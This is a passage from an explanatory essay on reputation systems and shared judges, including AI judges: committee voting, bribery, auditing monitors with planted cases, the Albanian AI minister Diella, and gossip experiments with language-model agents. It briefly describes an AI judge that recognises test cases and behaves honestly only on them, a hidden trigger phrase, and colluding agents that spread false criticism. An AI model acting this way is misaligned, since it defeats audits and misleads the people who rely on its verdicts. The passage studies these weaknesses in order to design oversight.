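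Larger committees help more when each member is inaccurate. If members err 20% of the time, cooperation under a single judge needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above 1.67. A majority vote of three lowers this threshold to 1.26, and a majority vote of five lowers it to 1.13. At a 2% error rate, the threshold under a single judge is only 1.04, so adding judges can lower it very little.

A strict committee can also make bias worse. In the earlier example, the judge condemned 30% of right conduct by a minority making up 10% of the population and 2% of right conduct by everyone else, and minority members earned about 65% as much as the majority. If a second judge with the same error rates makes its mistakes independently and both must approve, the committee condemns 51% of the minority's right conduct, and minority members earn only about 40% as much as the majority. If one approval is enough, the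 committee condemns 9% and they earn about 89% as much, but this tolerant kind of committee is also the easiest to bribe.

These benefits depend on the members making different mistakes, which copies of one language model mostly won't do. Suppose a model errs in 20% of cases, and in three quarters of those every copy makes the same mistake. Cooperation then needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above 1.46 under a majority vote of three copies, compared with 1.26 under three independent judges. However many copies vote, the required ratio can't fall below 1.43, because voting can't correct the mistakes that all copies share, which occur in 15% of cases.

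Nobody has measured that share for judgments of cooperation, but GPT-5 mini seldom departed from its own majority verdict when Sharma and colleagues repeated a case. A panel of copies would therefore have changed few verdicts and would have repeated the model's consistent mistakes. Models from different developers should make a better panel, though *Monocultural Biases* describes correlated biases that suggest their mistakes would not be independent either.

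A panel is also a poor defence against a trick that works on most of its members. If a trick fools each of three independent judges 85% of the time, it fools a majority of them 94% of the time. Requiring all three to approve cuts the trick's success rate to 61%, which is too low for a free trick to spread at b/c = 5. But if the judges are copies and a text that fools one fools them all, the success rate stays at 85%.

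### How a judge gains followers

A committee is useful only if people act on its verdicts. Radzvilavicius and colleagues tested whether people would do so by adding one person who followed a committee to 49 discriminators who relied on their own opinions. If following the committee made no difference to payoffs, it would spread to the whole population in one run out of 50, so a higher rate meant that following increased payoffs.

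Under Stern Judging, a strict committee easily gained followers, but it promoted cooperation only later. People who judge alone disagree so much that few of them satisfy every member of a strict committee. The first follower therefore sees almost everyone as bad and refuses to help them, and so gives up less than the others do. Refusing doesn't make the follower's reputation worse than anyone else's, because under private Stern Judging people think badly of everybody half the time. As more people follow the committee, more of them earn good verdicts and help one another.

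A tolerant committee struggled for the opposite reason. Its first follower saw most people as good and helped them, but got little in return and still had a bad reputation with half the population. Under tolerant Stern Judging, following the committee was advantageous only when b/c was above about 50.

Empathy, meaning that people assess a donor by the donor's own view of the recipient, often kept a committee from gaining followers, although a strict committee under Stern Judging could still gain them. People are therefore likely to be most drawn to a shared judge where they disagree most, which is also where they would find it hardest to manage without one.

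### Letting people choose the judge

Competition might give a judge a reason to do the job well. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models two monitors who sell information about reputations. Each monitor watches an encounter with some probability, and its costs rise steeply as that probability approaches 1. When a monitor doesn't watch, it invents a verdict, calling people good as often as the average person is good.

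Occasionally, one monitor tries a slightly different fee or level of surveillance. Discriminators, who are the only customers, compare how well they would do with each monitor, then vote. The less popular monitor copies the more popular one. Nakamura and Dieckmann call this voting by hands, because customers state a preference without moving.

Voting could turn monitors who watched nobody into useful ones. With b/c = 10 and a 10% error rate, this worked under both Stern Judging and Simple Standing when half the population started out as discriminators, but failed when only 30% did. It also required people to respond to a monitor's quality faster than they changed their own behaviour. If they gave up on helping first, nobody was left to reward the monitors for doing better. Under Image Scoring, voting never produced stable cooperation.

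A monitor can win the competition while producing less cooperation than its rival. A monitor using Stern Judging always beats one using Simple Standing, because its customers receive more help from the other monitor's customers than they give back. Yet Stern Judging produced less cooperation than Simple Standing and required more frequent monitoring, with almost complete surveillance even when watching was expensive. No rule wins against every rival, since Simple Standing beats Image Scoring, and Image Scoring can beat Stern Judging when there are many defectors.

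Stern Judging works poorly with two judges because their disagreements lead to more disagreements, as they do when people each judge for themselves. Adding a second judge therefore brings back some of the disagreement that a shared judge is supposed to remove, unless the second judge replaces a bad one.

Nakamura and Dieckmann leave bribed monitors to future work. Voters would probably not notice a corrupt monitor until bribery was already common, because rare bribery barely lowers their payoffs. Suppose half the discriminators use a corrupt monitor and half an honest one, and 1% of the population bribes the corrupt monitor. The corrupt monitor's customers bear the cost of helping a briber in 1% of their turns as donor, which takes 0.01 per round from a payoff of nearly 4. The honest monitor condemns them for helping bribers, but the corrupt monitor also condemns the honest monitor's customers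 for refusing, so the losses from being condemned cancel out.

### Would the majority vote out a biased judge?

There are no groups in the voting model, but its rule shows what might happen if there were. Monitor 1's share of the vote is

e^(απ₁) / (e^(απ₁) + e^(απ₂)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the payoffs that voters expect from each monitor and α is how strongly they respond to the difference. Suppose voters choose between a fair judge and the judge who condemns 30% of the minority's right conduct, and whoever wins will judge everyone. At b/c = 5, a majority member earns 3.92 under the fair judge and 3.95 under the biased one. A minority member earns 3.92 and 2.55.

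The published simulations include α = 10 and α = 100. With α = 10, almost every minority member votes for the fair judge, but the biased judge still wins with about 51% of the total vote. With α = 100, the biased judge gets about 85%, because more majority members respond to their slight advantage.

The majority gains so little that some sympathy for the minority, or a few friends in it, could reverse the result. A majority voting only in its own interest would not remove the judge until the bias hurt the majority too, as it did in the earlier example where the minority stopped helping.

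Requiring a judge to win a majority in each group would protect the minority earlier. But it would also let any group veto a fair judge, including a group that had benefited from an unfair one.

### Why a few judges are easier to watch than everyone

People who can't police one another may still be able to police a judge, and *The social leverage effect* explains why that can be easier. It models two problems, one inside the other. The harder one is whether to honour a stranger's trust, a decision that requires a large sacrifice and that others seldom see. The easier one is whether to contribute to an institution that monitors such dealings and punishes cheats.

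In the numerical examples, others see 25% of ordinary dealings but 75% of decisions about whether to contribute to the institution, and contributing costs a third as much as honouring trust. Contributing therefore requires only about a ninth as much patience as honouring trust, before counting the institution's own effects. Even when reputation is too weak to make people deal honestly, it can still make them support an institution that does.

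The difficulty of the harder problem is measured by how patient someone would have to be to behave well for reputation alone. Above a difficulty of 1, nobody is patient enough, so cooperation is impossible without an institution. An institution that produced three units of monitoring and punishment from each unit contributed kept some cooperation going even at difficulties above 3, if the population was patient. An institution that produced only a third of a unit made little difference.

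Villages in rural Japan hired detectives to catch and fine people who overused communal forests. A detective could have taken bribes or imposed unfair fines, but villagers could watch a few detectives far more easily than they could watch the whole forest.

This incentive works only when other people can see the judge misbehave. A detective who demands money from innocent villagers will soon have enemies, but one who quietly lets a friend off may never be found out. Officials in the model can fail to contribute, but they can't use the institution for their own gain, a possibility left to further research. Judging reputations adds another difficulty, because people must learn about the judge's conduct from someone else. If the judge also decides which critics count as trustworthy, the judge has little incentive to stay honest.

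### Why people stop watching

In the umpire model described earlier, players stop paying to check umpires once nearly all umpires are honest, and corruption returns. Lee and colleagues show that corruption can spread by chance, even when corrupt umpires earn the same as honest ones. This happens when every player trusts the umpire and cooperates, because nobody then offers a bribe. One corrupt newcomer among N umpires takes over with probability 1/N.

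Corruption therefore returns less often when there are many umpires. If people rarely experiment and new strategies enter both populations equally often, there are (19N + 87)/109 honest umpires for every corrupt one in the long run. About 72% of umpires are honest when there are ten, and about 95% when there are a hundred. Within the limits of the model, the sizes of the bribe, the fee and the fine don't affect this ratio.

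A population with one shared judge loses this protection, because if that judge becomes corrupt, every verdict does too. Lee and colleagues suggest that regular elections may have spread in response to the recurring need to restore honest institutions.

In a statement from IIASA (2019), an Austrian research institute, co-author Ulf Dieckmann concludes that people must keep up costly vigilance even when corruption seems low. The bribery model shows how little room there may be to cut back. At b/c = 5 and a 10% tax, auditors who start at Nβ = 5 make bribery unprofitable, but if they cut their checks by 30%, it becomes profitable again. A fixed timetable, with money set aside in advance, would stop auditors from cutting back merely because they had found nothing. It wouldn't stop them from checking carelessly, which is harder to prevent because careless and careful auditors will both usually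 report that they found nothing wrong.

### Testing the judge with planted cases

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) proposes a way to tell the two apart. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him extra for finding a mismatch, he can invent one, but if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count the money.

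Ann's solution is to take money from the till now and then without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

The rewards have to make checking pay better than guessing. Suppose checking costs the monitor 1, and 5% of cases are planted. In Rahman's scheme, the monitor earns about 1.05 for correctly reporting an ordinary case and 20 for spotting a planted one. A monitor who always reports that nothing is wrong earns 1 on average. One who checks earns 2, or 1 after the cost of checking, so slightly larger rewards make checking worthwhile. If only 1% of cases were planted, the reward for spotting one would have to be about 100.

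Organisations already use tests like this. American airport authorities project images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, and police departments have left wallets full of marked money near officers to see whether they hand them in. Rahman gives these examples to illustrate the practice, not to show how well it works. The experiment with pollution auditors provides better evidence that checks can change verdicts, although it also changed how the auditors were paid and assigned.

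Planted cases can also deter bribery. If undercover testers make a share t of all the offers a judge receives and take their money back afterwards, the judge gains by accepting an offer of B only if (1 − t)B exceeds ts, where s is the salary at risk. For a judge who earns an ordinary income of 3.53 and would lose one round's pay, accepting bribes at b/c = 5 is unprofitable if testers make at least 29% of the offers. That takes five testers when there are ten real offers, but about 42 when there are a hundred. The method therefore works best while corruption is rare, which is when ordinary auditors are tempted to stop looking.

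Planted cases are also the best way to detect a biased judge because the tester already knows the right answer, which is not true in an ordinary comparison of verdicts. If a judge wrongly condemns 2% of one group's good conduct and 30% of another's, 50 planted records of good conduct from each group should produce about one bad verdict in the first group and 15 in the second. This works even after the second group has stopped helping and provides few real examples of good conduct. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 2% against 12%, might take about 200 records from each group.

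Planting test cases fails if the judge can tell which ones they are. Rahman notes that the worker in his model could tell the monitor which cases were planted. A judge who could recognise test cases without being told could also treat them honestly while selling or neglecting the rest. Testers also find only the failures they think to look for. For example, a hundred records with different names won't reveal a judge who gives good verdicts to anyone who includes a particular phrase.

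### Hiding the price of a bribe

Another approach is to give each monitor random incentives that only the monitor knows, so that a briber has to guess what they are. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) finds that this can benefit an employer, though whether it is the best policy depends on what the parties already know about each other.

Uncertainty about judges' prices can deter bribery. With b/c = 5 and a 10% tax, an honest person keeps 3.53. If every judge would sell a good verdict for 1, a briber earns 4 and bribery spreads. Now suppose half the judges would accept almost nothing, the other half would accept no less than 2, and bribers can't tell them apart. Offering 2 always works but leaves only 3. A tiny offer works half the time and earns about 2.6 on average, counting the rounds in which the briber has an ordinary defector's reputation. Both strategies earn less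 than honesty, although the average price is still 1.

But a briber who could start with a tiny offer and raise it after each refusal would pay 1 on average and earn 4 again. Random incentives deter bribery only if haggling is risky, for instance because judges report the offers they refuse.

### Who controls an AI judge?

An AI system has no use for a salary and no fear of losing its job, so the incentives that keep a human judge honest have to apply to the people who build and run it. In September 2025, for example, Albania's government made an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, aiming to remove corruption from public tenders. The state agency that had developed Diella later came under investigation for alleged tender rigging.

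When the investigation became public, the allegations had not been tested in court, nobody had reported any misuse of Diella itself, and the system had done little in procurement. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether an AI judge resists corruption better than an official does. The case does illustrate that other people can still influence contracts after the official who signs them is replaced.

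In the bribery model, the relevant salary is that of whoever can change the system's instructions, records or published verdicts. If several people can each do this alone, a briber needs to pay only the cheapest, but if every change needs two signatures, the briber has to pay both signatories. A human committee that requires unanimous approval raises the price of a bribe in the same way. Unlike the committee's extra votes, though, the extra signatures don't cause honest people to be condemned more often, because signatories approve changes to the system rather than verdicts on individuals.

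Planted cases would reveal a general loss of accuracy but could miss a change that helped only a few named people. To catch that, outsiders would need to rerun a random sample of real cases on the approved version of the system and compare the verdicts. The operator would have to keep old versions and the records they assessed. These checks would also give more people a chance to study the judge and learn how to manipulate it, so an operator might reasonably allow only independent auditors to run them, though the auditors would then need oversight too.

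### Can people leave a bad judge?

If the safeguards fail, people can stop listening to the judge, but someone who does so alone will sometimes refuse to help a person whom everybody else considers good, and lose their own good reputation. Radzvilavicius and colleagues found that once everyone followed a committee, people who trusted their own opinions usually couldn't displace those who followed it.

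Suppose everyone follows one judge who uses Stern Judging and errs 2% of the time, and the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping is 5. A person who starts judging independently comes to disagree with the judge about half the population, by the same process that ruins private Stern Judging. This person helps half the time, is in good standing half the time and earns 2, while everyone else earns 3.92.

People whom a biased judge treats unfairly may still do worse if they stop following it. A minority member whose right actions the judge condemns 30% of the time earns 2.55 by following the judge and about 1.3 by leaving on their own. An honest judge is effective because people stay loyal to it, but the same loyalty also protects a dishonest judge. Leaving as a group helps only if the group is large or its members deal mostly with one another.

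If the whole population leaves, the outcome depends on the norm. The table shows when two people who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, assuming neither misjudges what the donor did.

| Norm | If the donor helped | If the donor refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | disagree | disagree |
| Simple Standing | agree | disagree |
| Image Scoring | agree | agree |
| Shunning | disagree | agree |

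Stern Judging works so well with a trusted judge because it always takes the recipient's standing into account. Without a common source for that standing, observers who disagree about a recipient also disagree about whoever helps or refuses that recipient. Image Scoring avoids this problem only by ignoring the recipient's standing, so it cannot recognise when a refusal is justified.

Under Simple Standing, disagreements spread only when donors refuse to help, which they seldom do in a cooperative population. Defectors took over in the private simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, but a population that abandons its judge already consists largely of discriminators. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's result suggests that Simple Standing could keep those discriminators cooperating. A population that doubted its judge might therefore adopt Simple Standing in advance, accepting somewhat less cooperation now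 in case it had to manage without the judge later.

### Can gossip replace the judge?

People who stop trusting a judge can still tell one another what they have seen. Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), using language-model agents instructed to maximise their own long-term payoffs in a donation game. No pair met twice, so helping could benefit a donor only if other agents heard about it. After each encounter, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read the messages and compare them with their own experience.

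Without gossip, agents based on six of the eight models never helped, and the highest cooperation rate was 36%. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode went from never helping to always helping. The weaker results also varied widely between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, averaged 60% with a standard error of 22 percentage points over five runs.

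Zhu and colleagues also added two agents who never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two, because they checked the messages against their own experience and gradually stopped helping the liars. When agents could send only a 1 or a 0 instead of open-ended messages, cooperation fell sharply unless they had been told which number meant approval, and with several models it remained lower even then.

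These results are far better than those of Számadó and colleagues, whose simulations of gossip ended with no cooperation under Stern Judging once people could lie. But Számadó and colleagues let liars multiply over 10,000 generations. The scores that Zhu and colleagues report imply games of only eight rounds, in which each agent was the donor four times and no agent copied a more successful one. Their experiment shows that capable agents can withstand two liars for a short time, but it does not test whether lying would spread.

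Gossip of this kind also still partly depends on a central authority. Everyone reads the same public log, so whoever runs it could delete criticism or forge praise. The agents in each test also appear to have run on the same model, so they would probably interpret a message in the same way. People, or agents from different developers, might draw different conclusions from the same gossip, and under Stern Judging those differences would spread.

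Even with a reliable log, the agents might never start cooperating. Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation if agents value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one, which is 20% when b/c is 5. But if everyone else refuses to help regardless of the gossip, no agent gains by helping. A population that gives up on its judge after cooperation has collapsed may therefore have only refusals to gossip about.
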